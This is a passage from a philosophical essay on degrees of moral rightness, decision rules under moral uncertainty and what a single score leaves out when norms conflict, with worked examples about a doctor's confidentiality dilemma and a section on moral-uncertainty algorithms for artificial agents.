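A person who learns that A, B and C are right to degrees 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 still has to decide which to do. Peterson separates this decision from the moral verdict and asks what a rational person would do if they wanted only to act as morality requires. He lists five possible answers, which the table applies to his three acts.

| Rule | A (0.5) | B (0.9) | C (0.5) |
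|---|---|---|---|
| Any act that isn't entirely wrong is permitted | yes | yes | yes |
| Only the most right act is permitted | no | yes | no |
| Any act that isn't more wrong than right is permitted | yes | yes | yes |
| There is no fact about what is permitted | – | – | – |
| Choose at random, in line with the degrees | 26% | 47% | 26% |

The second rule is the most natural, but it makes degrees much less important. On that rule the agent does exactly what an all-or-nothing theory would recommend if it classed B as right. Andrić and Tanyi add that Peterson would lose one of the advantages he claims. Critics have long complained that consequentialism requires too much of people, such as giving away a large part of their income for famine relief. Peterson answers that such a sacrifice damages the donor's own life and is therefore both right and wrong. If people must always do the most right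 act, he also has to show that giving so much away isn't the most right act. Lowering the requirement to "sufficiently right" would only raise the question of how right is sufficient.

Peterson recommended the last rule in his first book and left the choice open in a later article on the subject. In the full version, the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its "moral force". To calculate this force, the agent multiplies the option's degree of rightness on each aspect by the strength of that aspect and adds the products. If wellbeing and equality are equally strong and the options have the scores calculated earlier, A, B and C have forces of 1, 1.8 and 1. The agent then chooses B with a probability of 0.47, and so is more likely than not to do something less right. The rule also requires a number for the strength of each aspect, even though the theory started from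 the claim that there is no exact rate of exchange between them.

Randomising is meant to give every aspect its due in what the agent does. Brown objects that it doesn't. When the evidence for a claim is evenly balanced, one can divide one's belief by believing the claim to degree 1/2. Tossing a coin before acting is more like tossing a coin and then fully believing whatever comes up, which doesn't divide one's belief at all.

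Peterson answers with the example of two campus canteens, each better than the other in some respect. If the staff choose at random, about half will go to each on any day, and someone who eats there 200 days a year will go to each about 100 times. For a single lunch, he says that the division is in the mind. Until she sits down, the person assigns a probability of 1/2 to ending up in each canteen. The answer works well for repeated lunches, because she gets the advantages of each canteen on some days. It is much less convincing for a single decision, because being undecided beforehand gives her none of the advantages of the canteen she doesn't visit. Similarly, if the doctor reveals the patient's secret, the patient gains nothing from the doctor's earlier indecision.

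The advice to choose by weighted lottery becomes dangerous when much more is at stake on one side. In Howard-Snyder's example, Joe is driving to a lunch he promised to have with a friend when a child runs into the road and he hits her through no fault of his own. She will die without medical help, and he has no working phone. With the encyclopedia's illustrative weights of 100 for saving a child and 25 for keeping a promise, a lottery in proportion to moral force would give Joe a one-in-five chance of driving on to lunch. A weaker promise would lower that probability, but never to zero. Howard-Snyder thinks it would be crazy to tell Joe to do anything except help the child, and that seems right.

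One might defend randomising as protection against sequences of choices like the doctor's, where staying silent and then warning late is worse than warning at once. Peterson argues that his procedure avoids such losses. But Andrić and Tanyi point out that it uses only the scores for each aspect, not the overall degree of rightness. Someone who believes every act is simply right or wrong could follow the same procedure, at least when several acts are right. When only one is right, the lottery would sometimes select a wrong act. The case for a lottery therefore gives no special support to degrees of rightness.

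### What people mean by "right"

Peterson's later defence of degrees of rightness doesn't depend on consequentialism. His "gradualist hypothesis" is that moral language includes, and should include, concepts such as "somewhat right" and "almost entirely right", and that some acts really fit them. He distinguishes degrees from vagueness. The wrongness of a noisy party is vague because the party is clearly acceptable at 8 p.m. and clearly wrong at 3 a.m., with no obvious moment when it becomes wrong. Degrees of rightness can have sharp boundaries. For example, an act might be entirely right when no obligations conflict and partly right whenever they do. He hopes that intermediate verdicts could calm disputes such as the one over abortion, where each side now insists on a simple answer.

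He ran three surveys to find out whether people already talk this way. The first two went to students in engineering ethics classes at Texas A&M University in 2019 (n = 715) and 2020 (n = 578), and the third to American citizens who had voted in 2016 (n = 182). Not everyone answered every question. The table gives average agreement with the claim that something comes in degrees, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

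| What comes in degrees | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Moral rightness and wrongness | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Scientific evidence | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Scientific facts | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Mathematical truth | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Peterson's respondents treated rightness as a matter of degree, much more like colour than mathematics. Peterson also checked whether they were merely reporting that moral questions are controversial, but they still thought rightness came in degrees when nobody disagreed about the case.

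The result is less clear because the statement about morality combined the claims that rightness comes in degrees, that the boundary between right and wrong isn't always sharp, and that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. Someone who thinks only that there are borderline cases, like the party at midnight, has reason to agree with the second claim and might give the whole statement a 5 or a 6. The question therefore doesn't separate degrees from vagueness, a distinction Peterson himself makes.

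Other questions asked people to choose a verdict. For lying when it would have the best consequences, the most popular answer was that it is sometimes right to some degree but also wrong to some degree, which 88.2, 75.0 and 58.9 per cent chose in the three surveys. The surveys offered four, five and six possible answers, which Peterson thinks explains the decline. In the second, only 5.8 per cent chose an answer based on Hurka's idea of more and less serious wrongs. In the third, 17.8 per cent chose a relativist answer that the other surveys hadn't offered.

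The first survey also described particular acts. When a man lied about his qualifications to get a job he couldn't do, 91.3 per cent called it simply wrong. But 69.3 per cent gave the mixed answer about a husband who drove 15 miles an hour over the limit to get his wife, who was in severe pain, to hospital, and 71.5 per cent gave it about an airline captain who lied to prevent panic after the engines malfunctioned. Fewer people, 43.0 per cent, gave it about a woman who was speeding only to catch a flight. No more than 4 per cent of people in this survey consistently treated "right" and "wrong" as all-or-nothing terms across the different kinds of task.

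People may instead have meant that the husband's act was right in one way and wrong in another. Ross or Schmidt would agree with that and still call the act right. Peterson rejects this explanation, partly because people who were thinking about separate aspects should have found the question about lying unclear, and few respondents said they couldn't answer it. But a test in his third survey is evidence for the explanation. Half of the respondents chose from the original answers, and the other half chose a verdict on balance from answers that first granted that there were reasons both for and against what the person did.

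| Act | Mixed verdict, original answers | Mixed verdict, reasons granted first |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to get a job | 10.5% | 27.6% |
| Speeding to hospital | 49.5% | 12.6% |
| The captain's lie | 55.8% | 19.5% |

Once people could acknowledge both sides separately, most of the mixed verdicts on the husband and the captain disappeared. We would expect this if many people had been using "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree" to say that there were reasons on both sides. In the job case, mixed verdicts became more common, perhaps because the new wording suggested that there must be some reason in favor of the lie. Peterson finds no obvious explanation for the pattern, and each group had fewer than 100 people, so the study would be worth repeating before anyone relied on the result.

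Peterson also asked people to judge, in their own words, a case in which a woman pressures her 80-year-old father into having a COVID vaccine and exaggerates its benefits. Only 16.1 per cent of those who wrote freely gave a mixed verdict, compared with 46.5 per cent of those who could choose one from a list. He suggests that the list may have helped people to express a view they already held. It may also have given them the idea. Some people did give a mixed verdict unprompted, and one wrote that the act was "a little right and a little wrong", but this usage is much less common than one would infer from the multiple-choice figures.

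Another task avoided words of degree. People rated how similar pairs of acts were in their moral properties, and Peterson used the 2,830 ratings to place seven acts on a map. The speeding and lying cases fell between the clearly wrong act and the clearly right ones. He concludes that an all-or-nothing view can't explain the map, because if that view were true, the acts should have formed two clusters. But the map uses averages over many people. If half of them think speeding to hospital is simply right and half think it simply wrong, its average distance from a clearly right act will be about the same as from a clearly wrong one. It will then appear in the middle even though nobody thinks it belongs there.

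If better surveys confirmed Peterson's view of ordinary usage, they would count against a philosopher who claimed that the ordinary word "right" can't have degrees, provided that usage is a reliable guide to meaning, as Peterson assumes. They would matter less to Berker's claim about "required" and "forbidden", because people were asked about "right" and "wrong" and may not treat the two pairs of words alike. A philosopher could also use "right" as a technical term for the act one should choose. Peterson sees no point in a technical term that is less precise than the everyday one, but it may be useful to someone who has to choose an act.

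In any case, usage can't establish the second part of his hypothesis. Peterson himself says knowing the meaning of "unicorn" doesn't tell us whether there are any unicorns. Even if nearly everyone understands "somewhat right and somewhat wrong", it is still an open moral question whether the husband who broke the speed limit did anything wrong.

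## The share of weightings or theories that favour an act

The doctor may not know whether protecting the partner deserves a 6, a 3 or a 1. An act can still be scored by working out which act is best under each weighting the doctor can't rule out. Its score is the share of those weightings under which it comes first. This differs from the weighted share, which is calculated from the weights in a single table.

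### The acceptability index

The idea comes from operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, a method for groups whose members don't have to state their preferences. The method finds the valuations that would make each option the preferred one. Its acceptability index measures how large a variety of valuations supports an option. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the method to cover second and lower places as well.

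Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, set out the calculation for the simplest case:

1. Score each option on each criterion, with higher scores for better results.
2. Choose weights for the criteria that are not negative and add up to 1. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.
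3. Rank the options. An option's rank is 1 plus the number of options with a higher total.
4. Repeat this for all the other weightings or, in practice, for a large and well-spread sample of them.
5. Add up the probabilities of the weightings on which the option ranks first.

The index for option a is ∫ f(w) dw over the weightings w that rank a first, where f is the probability density of the weightings.

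Suppose the doctor can also try to persuade the patient to tell the partner. Protection has weight w and confidentiality has weight 1 − w, and the scores are invented.

| Option | Protection | Confidentiality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the partner | 1 | 0 | w |
| Stay silent | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Persuade the patient | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.1w |

Silence is best when w is below 0.333, the point at which 1 − w equals 0.7 − 0.1w. Persuasion is best when w is between 0.333 and 0.636, and warning is best when w is above 0.636. If w is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each act's acceptability index is the length of the range in which it is best.

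| Option | First | Second | Third | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the partner | 0.364 | 0.136 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay silent | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persuade the patient | 0.303 | 0.697 | 0 | 0.65 |

Persuasion has the lowest share of first places, but it is never the worst option and it has the highest average total. It also beats silence on 67 per cent of weightings and warning on 64 per cent, figures that Arcidiacono and colleagues call pairwise winning indices. The acceptability index has the same fault as elections in which each voter names only one candidate, where a candidate everybody finds acceptable can come last. But the compromise act scored highest on Peterson's degrees of rightness.

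Adding a similar option can also lower an act's share, because the two options split the weightings that favour them. Suppose a colleague could talk to the patient instead, and this option scores 0.65 on both criteria. The colleague's attempt is best on 15 per cent of weightings, and the share of the doctor's own attempt drops from 0.303 to 0.167, although nothing about it has changed.

The other ranks help to correct for this. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) recommends looking for options whose index is above zero for the first places and close to zero for the last ones, and only persuasion meets both conditions. But a full table of ranks no longer gives each option a single score.

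Lahdelma and colleagues' method produces two further figures for each option. The central weight vector is the average of the weightings that put the option first, and represents the typical valuation favouring it. For persuasion, it places a weight of about 0.485 on protection. The confidence factor is the probability that the option is best for someone with those typical weights when its scores are uncertain. If the patient refuses, persuasion scores only 0.1 and 0.6 and cannot be best on any weighting. A 20 per cent chance of refusal lowers its acceptability index to 0.242 and gives it a confidence factor of 0.8. The index combines doubts about what matters with doubts about what will happen, while the central weight vector and confidence factor separate them.

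### How probable is each weighting?

The shares also depend on the probabilities of the weightings, as the table shows for the doctor's three options.

| Assumption | Silence | Persuasion | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| w uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.303 | 0.364 |
| w uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.758 | 0.159 |
| w most likely near 0.5, with a triangular density | 0.222 | 0.513 | 0.264 |
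| w uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.273 | 0.727 |
| Confidentiality weighs 1, protection uniform from 0 to 10 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.825 |
| Protection weighs 1, confidentiality uniform from 0 to 10 | 0.8 | 0.143 | 0.057 |

Leaving out extreme weightings is enough to move persuasion from last place to first. The last two rows are more troubling. Both treat a range of weights as equally probable and differ only in which consideration serves as the unit, yet one strongly favours warning and the other silence. Treating all weightings alike is therefore not neutral, because the result depends on how one writes the weights down.

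Arcidiacono and colleagues note that users of the method often assume equal probabilities when they have no information about preferences, and that this needn't be true. They propose inferring the probabilities from judgements about particular options. Firm judgements can exclude some weightings. If the doctor is sure that warning is better than silence, w must be above 0.5, as in the fourth row. Less certain judgements help to select a reference weighting, and the other sampled weightings get lower probabilities the further they are from it. If the reference were w = 0.6, which matches the original totals of 6 for the warning and 4 against, persuasion's share would approach 1 as the probabilities became more concentrated around the reference.

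This is better than assuming equal probabilities, provided the judgements come from cases the doctor finds easier. Otherwise the method would mostly return the opinion that went into it.

### Permissible preferences

Using the shares assumes that it makes sense to assign probabilities to weightings. That seems right if there is one correct weighting and the doctor doesn't know which it is. If several weightings are equally reasonable, the probabilities may not measure anything.

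Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, models this second possibility with a set of rationally permissible preference orderings and no probabilities. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and they are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. They are on a par if one permissible ordering ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. An ordering may also have a gap between two options, meaning that it ranks neither above the other and doesn't rank them equally. Two options are incomparable if every permissible ordering has a gap between them.

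Suppose any weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is permissible for protection. Persuasion is then better than silence, because its total is higher throughout this range. Warning is on a par with both. The small-improvement argument relies on this pattern.

The model considers whole orderings because separate ranges for each option lose information. Joshua Gert had proposed giving each item a range of permissible strengths of preference, and counting one item as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Rabinowicz tests this on a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa. Adding 100 dollars improves either trip, but neither improved trip need be better than the other trip without the money. Gert's rule is inconsistent with this. Each improved trip's range must lie entirely above the range of the same trip without the money, so improving the trip whose range reaches higher puts it above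 both original trips. The same problem arises for the doctor if a better way of warning raises the warning's score for protection from 1 to 1.01. The totals for the two warnings range from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 1.01, which overlap almost completely, even though the improved warning scores higher whenever protection has any weight.

Rabinowicz also tentatively suggests that an option is worthy of choice when at least one permissible ordering places nothing above it. This is close to requiring an acceptability index above zero. With w between 0.4 and 0.7, both persuasion and warning qualify. If w were uniformly distributed over that range, their shares would be 0.79 and 0.21, but the difference wouldn't matter on this view, because a doctor may adopt any permissible ordering, even an unusual one. In a 2012 paper, Rabinowicz accepted that the model was open to objections and proposed treating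 a preference as a difference between two degrees of favouring.

If the only permissible orderings are those for w = 0 and w = 1, the test implies that persuasion isn't worse than either alternative, because each ordering ranks it above a different one, but neither ranks it first. Rabinowicz doubts that choosing such an option could be justified. His doubt is reasonable if the doctor is free to adopt either ordering, but much less so if one ordering is correct and the doctor can't tell which, because persuasion then avoids the worst outcome in either case.

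### The act most likely to be permissible

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider someone whose credence, or degree of belief, is divided among several moral theories. Each theory ranks the options by choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. For most purposes, they count an option as permissible on a theory if that theory ranks no other option higher.

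One rule, called My Favorite Theory, is to follow the theory with the most credence. Its results depend on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism, which permits killing one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. Under the rule, she should kill. If she then notices that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each 0.3, the rule implies that she should not kill, even though both versions still permit it. The count share of considerations had the same problem when the doctor split a row.

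Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, count two theories as one only if the person is certain that the two will never conflict over what to do. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person may then have very little credence in their favourite theory. Someone with 0.02 credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of a rival would have to follow utilitarianism, even when the act it requires is wrong according to all 98 versions.

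Adding up the credence in all the theories that permit an act solves this problem. The total is the probability that the act is permissible, and the rule My Favorite Option selects the act with the highest probability. This probability is an acceptability index with theories in place of weightings, and like the index based on weightings, it ignores how much is at stake.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with credences of 0.51 and 0.49 in two theories. In a version of their case adapted to the doctor, the infection is only a mild cold. Under the first theory, the warning is harmless and silence is slightly wrong, while under the second, breaking a confidence is seriously wrong. The numbers for choiceworthiness are invented.

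| Option | First theory (0.51) | Second theory (0.49) | Probability permissible | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the partner | 0 | −100 | 0.51 | −49 |
| Stay silent | −1 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.51 |

Warning is slightly more likely to be permissible, but it risks a grave wrong to avoid a minor one. MacAskill and colleagues think warning would be reckless. They recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of an option's choiceworthiness on each theory, weighted by the credence in that theory. On these numbers the doctor should stay silent unless the credence in the first theory is above 0.99.

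A compromise can be the right choice even when every theory under consideration counts it as wrong. In another of their cases, Susan gives equal credence to the views that chimpanzees' welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Option A is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way, so its probability of being permissible is 0, compared with 0.5 for A and C. But if an extreme wrong scores −100, a slight wrong −1 and a permissible act 0, B has an expected choiceworthiness of −1, compared with −50 for A and C. Any rule that allows only acts that are best on at least one theory excludes B.

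The main argument for using expected values here is that people already use them for uncertainty about facts. Suppose someone believes it is wrong to eat a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. They can't tell whether their doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if finding out which it was could reverse their decision about eating chicken. It can make sense to give moral truths probabilities even if, unlike facts about chickens, they couldn't have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7.

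Critics object that the rule is too demanding. Peter Singer argued that members of affluent countries must give away a large part of their income, and even someone who rejects his argument should allow that he might be right. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the result depends on the credence and the stakes. They estimate that saving a child's life costs about 3,200 dollars. To them, refusing to spend that sum to remove a one-in-ten risk that a child drowns seems clearly wrong, but this is much less clear when the risk is one in a hundred. They infer that keeping the money is inappropriate for someone with at least 0.1 credence in Singer's view, and perhaps appropriate below 0.01. This is a fair answer to the objection that any credence at all would be enough, but many undecided people have a credence between the two figures, where the argument gives no clear verdict.

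### Comparing stakes across theories

The doctor's −100 and −1 come from different theories, and it isn't obvious that they share a unit. If each theory uses an interval scale, its unit is arbitrary. Dividing the second theory's numbers by 1,000 turns its −100 into −0.1. Warning then has an expected choiceworthiness of −0.049, against −0.51 for silence, so the recommendation switches from silence to warning. The probability that an act is permissible doesn't change, because it depends on the theories' verdicts and not on the sizes of their numbers.

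Some pairs of theories seem to share a measure. Suppose Susan is unsure which of two views is right, and they agree about everything except chimpanzees. She could use their shared judgments about humans to compare them. It is much harder to find a common measure for utilitarianism and a theory of strict duties. MacAskill and colleagues hold that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and that one can put theories on a common scale even when such comparisons aren't meaningful.

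Their proposal for that case is variance voting, which gives every theory's scores the same spread by subtracting the theory's average score from each option's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation. If the average and standard deviation cover only the two options in a single choice, though, the difference in stakes disappears. The second theory's 0 and −100 become 1 and −1, as do the first theory's 0 and −1, so warning wins again by 0.51 to 0.49.

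The size of the stakes matters again if each theory's spread is averaged over many situations. Suppose half of the doctor's cases are like this one, and in the other half the options differ by only 1 on the second theory. On the first theory, they always differ by 1. After the adjustment, the difference on the second theory is 2.83 in the serious cases and 0.03 in the others, while on the first theory it is always 2. Once these differences are weighted by credence, the second theory determines the choice in the serious cases (1.39 to 1.02) and the first theory determines it in the rest. So the doctor's decision about this patient depends partly on which other patients the doctor expects to see, which is hard to justify ethically.

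### Planning under moral uncertainty

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) was the first paper to turn these ideas into working algorithms for an artificial agent. Each theory has its own rewards and a credence set by the designer. The agent acts in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes.

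In one version of the trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit X people. The researchers chose the rewards themselves.

| Act | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

When X is more than 2, diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise that is best on neither theory. Ecoffet and Lehman first tried what they call Nash voting, which trains a separate simulated player for each theory. Each player has the same budget of votes to cast for or against acts. The agent multiplies each player's votes by the credence in its theory and performs the act with the highest total. Each player did best by putting all its votes on its favourite act, so the theory with more credence won outright and, apart from minor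 artefacts, the agent never diverted the trolley. In a simpler version with a single choice, raising the number of people at risk made no difference either. The number mattered somewhat when each player had to save votes for a second choice with unknown stakes.

Variance voting, with each theory's spread averaged over the situations the agent meets, produced the compromise when the credences were fairly close. It was also sensitive to the stakes, but an option that neither theory ever favours could change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" act, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one, to a choice between hitting one person and letting the trolley hit X people. This widens the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological scores, and the agent often switched to doing nothing. As a rough illustration, if X is 10 and the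 scores are adjusted within this single choice, adding doomsday raises the credence that utilitarianism needs to win from 0.5 to 0.77.

Some fault of this kind is hard to avoid. Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting rule can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid making one voter a dictator. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore don't name a best algorithm, and suggest that the choice may depend on the theories and the setting.

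*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses neither credences nor a common scale. The people who must approve a system rank the moral theories, with ties allowed, and each theory can use its own kind of information, such as utilities or duties. The planner then evaluates a decision in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against the decision if it violates a theory, an alternative could have avoided the violation, and the decision made the violation more likely than the alternative did. If every act is open to such criticism, the planner chooses the act least likely to face it.

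In the introductory example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. The company can be criticised for making the beauty product, because it gave up that chance, but not for research that fails, because it accepted the risk of failure when it decided. This score is also a share, but of an act's possible futures instead of the theories that permit it.

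In the main example, a diabetic called Hal has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery. If he takes hers, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If each death counts as −10, taking the insulin has an expected utility of −5, compared with −8.4 for waiting both hours. A theory that forbids stealing would favour waiting. Ranking the theories lets the planner take account of both without deciding how much utility to subtract for a theft. But a ranking doesn't show how much more confident people are in one theory than in another, so credences of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same order as 0.99 and 0.01.

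## What one number leaves out when norms conflict

Every score so far starts with a list and ends with a number. The list is the act's profile, which has one entry for each consideration or norm. A short argument concludes that the number must omit something important:

1. Acts with different profiles can have the same score.
2. Some of the differences between those profiles matter morally.
3. So the score omits something that matters morally.

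The first premise is mathematical and has few exceptions. The second is a moral claim, and its strength depends on how the score is used. The doctor has to choose an act, may have to explain it to the patient, and may then have to make amends. A number could be good enough for choosing the act but useless for explaining it or making amends.

### Different profiles with the same score

Suppose an act protects the partner to degree x and respects confidentiality to degree y, both from 0 to 1, and its score is ax + by, with positive weights a and b. If x rises by bt and y falls by at, where t is any small number, the first change adds abt to the score and the second subtracts it. The score stays the same although the profile is different.

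With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, trying to persuade the patient has the profile (0.6, 0.7) and scores 0.64. The profiles (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) also score 0.64. Only the best possible profile, (1, 1), and the worst, (0, 0), have scores that no other profile shares.

A more complicated formula also gives different profiles the same score, as long as it is continuous, meaning that the score never jumps when the profile changes very slightly. With two considerations, the possible profiles are points in a square. If the score is the same all the way around a closed loop in that square, many profiles share it. Otherwise, the score is lowest at one point on the loop and highest at another, and two routes along the loop connect them. A continuous score passes through every value in between on both routes, so at least two profiles share each of those values. Adding considerations doesn't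 help, because we can hold the others fixed and repeat the argument with the first two.

A single number can record how an action scores on two norms if each norm has a limited number of grades. Suppose protection gets a whole-number grade x from 0 to 9, and confidentiality gets a grade y on the same scale. The formula 10x + y gives every pair of grades a different score, so 47 always means a 4 for protection and a 7 for confidentiality. But the formula also makes one point of protection count as much as ten points of confidentiality. A scorer who thinks the two matter equally would add the grades instead, and then an action with a 4 for protection and a 7 for confidentiality would get the same total as one with a 7 for protection and a 4 for confidentiality.

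Another option is to accept a score that can jump when the underlying values change slightly. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.47 and 0.82 gives 0.4872, from which both values can be recovered. But the resulting ranking is hard to defend. An act with 0.40 for protection and 0.00 for confidentiality scores 0.4000. It ranks above an act with 0.39 for protection and 0.99 for confidentiality, which scores 0.3999.

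### When no number gives the right order

A score can lose information about profiles and still rank them correctly, but for some moral views no score can give the correct ranking. Suppose protection has strict lexical priority over confidentiality. Then any gain in protection, however small, outweighs every gain in confidentiality, and confidentiality matters only between acts that protect equally well. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no real-valued function, continuous or not, can represent an order of this kind.

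To see why, suppose such a score existed. At each level of protection, compare an act that keeps the secret completely with one that doesn't keep it at all. The first must score higher, leaving a gap between their scores. Both acts at any higher level of protection must score above both of these, so the gaps for different levels never overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level has its own fraction. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. There are therefore more levels of protection than fractions, so the score can't exist.

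Giving protection a very large weight only approximates lexical priority. If protection has a weight of 1,000 and confidentiality a weight of 1, an act that protects the partner better by 0.0005 gains half a point, which is still less than the one point for full confidentiality.

The proof requires the higher norm to vary continuously, as the probability of infection does. If the higher norm instead concerns the number of people infected, a score can rank the options correctly by subtracting 2 points for each infection and adding at most 1 point for confidentiality. Even when no score can represent the order, the doctor can still choose by comparing the options on protection first and considering confidentiality only if they tie.

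Few philosophers would give either norm this kind of priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* raises two problems with ranking moral rules to settle every conflict. Preventing harm can't always come before keeping promises, because the harm may be mild and the promise very important. A single rule can also conflict with itself, as when the mother in *Sophie's Choice* has an equally strong reason to save each child. Debreu's result therefore rules out scoring only for someone who believes in an absolute ranking, and everyone else still has to consider whether the differences lost in a score matter.

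### Which losses matter

The table lists three things the doctor might do. The patient's partner ends up protected in each case, and the weights are again invented.

| What the doctor does | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the partner | 6 | 3 for the broken confidence, 1 for other patients' lost trust |
| Tricks the patient into telling the partner | 6 | 3 for the lie, 1 for other patients' lost trust |
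| Cancels a day's clinic to persuade the patient | 6 | 0.1 for each of 40 delayed appointments |

All three have a weighted share of 0.6 and a net weight of 2. The first two differ in which norm the doctor breaks. If the weights are right, neither act is better, so this difference doesn't affect the choice. But it matters a great deal to the patient, who will want to know whether the doctor lied to them or told somebody their secret. It also affects how the doctor can make amends, which after a lie can start with telling the truth. A disclosure can't be taken back, but the doctor can say who knows and promise to tell nobody else.

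Later disagreement about the weights also affects the choice. A hospital committee that thinks a lie deserves a weight of 5 can recalculate the score from the profile, but not from the number 0.6 alone.

A score also leaves out whom a person owes something to. Greenspan (1983) discusses the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's example of a doctor who has two patients in equal need and can save only one. Saving either patient gets the same score, which seems correct for a single choice. But the doctor will have to speak to the family of the patient who dies, and the score doesn't show which family that is. If the choice were about something less final, such as the last appointment of the day, it might also matter who missed out last time.

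The size of the stakes is the easiest loss to repair, because one can report the totals beside the score, as with trivial and tragic ties. This is as necessary for the net weight as for the weighted share, since 6 against 4 and 600 against 598 both give a net weight of 2. Whoever bears the 598 has much more to complain about than whoever bears the 4. The doctor also has far more reason to look for a third option in the second case, so leaving out the totals affects what to do next even if it doesn't affect the choice between the first two options.

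The last difference, between one grave breach and many slight ones, separates the first act in the table from the third. Forty patients who wait an extra week may each deserve a short apology, while the patient whose secret was revealed deserves a long conversation. Whether this difference also affects the choice depends on whether small burdens add up to a large one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lisa Tessman thinks that some moral requirements are non-negotiable. Violating one imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can counterbalance. A weighted sum can't represent such a requirement, because enough small benefits will offset any finite weight. If Tessman is right, the sum misrepresents these conflicts even for someone who only wants to decide what to do. Someone who accepts addition will reply that the violation was given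 too little weight.

### What remains after the right choice

The second premise is most plausible for amends. The usual evidence for it is moral residue, which is what someone still owes or regrets after justifiably overriding a genuine moral claim. The classic discussion is Bernard Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency" (reprinted in *Problems of the Self*), which compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires.

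Suppose someone believes that a certain man became a minister in October 1964 and that he is a Conservative. If they learn that no Conservative took office then, they have to give up at least one of these beliefs, and nothing remains of a belief once they decide it is false. But an unsatisfied desire can survive as regret for what the person missed. Williams thinks moral claims are more like desires in this respect. A doctor who decides to warn the partner doesn't discover that the duty of confidentiality was a mistake. The doctor may regret breaking it and try to make it up to the patient, while still convinced that the warning was right.

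Williams rejects the charge that it is irrational to regret an act that was for the best. He answers that decent people do have such regrets, and that regret over a broken promise can be a reassuring sign that a person takes promises seriously. This regret also has moral content. Mere distress might explain how someone feels after causing pain, but a person who minds having broken a promise must be thinking of the promise as something to keep.

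Williams's most extreme case is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Williams says that even if Agamemnon accepts that his responsibilities to the army justified the sacrifice, only a glib moralist would call him irrational for lying awake at night. He lies awake because he is certain that he has killed his daughter, not because he doubts his choice.

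Williams also rejects R. M. Hare's view that a conflict shows that one's principles are too simple and need revision. On Hare's view, if the doctor adopts the rule "keep confidences unless a partner is in danger", the next such case will bring no conflict, and the doctor can regret only having had a bad rule in the first case. This leaves out regret for breaking the patient's confidence. Williams adds that one may instead learn to avoid situations where both claims apply. Marcus made this a general principle in her 1980 article *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*, arguing that people should arrange their lives and institutions to reduce moral conflict. For example, a clinic could ask every new patient for permission to notify partners. Someone who sees only that the warning scored 0.6 and was the best option has no reason to suggest asking for permission in advance.

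These examples support the second premise, because regret and amends concern a particular claim and usually a particular person. The examples alone don't show that anything was wrong with the choice or with using the score to make it.

### Did both duties really apply?

Williams and Marcus go further and conclude that in some conflicts the agent really ought to do each of two things but can't do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a genuine dilemma when neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's case, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. This isn't a genuine dilemma, because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning the weapon on time, and the man can return it later.

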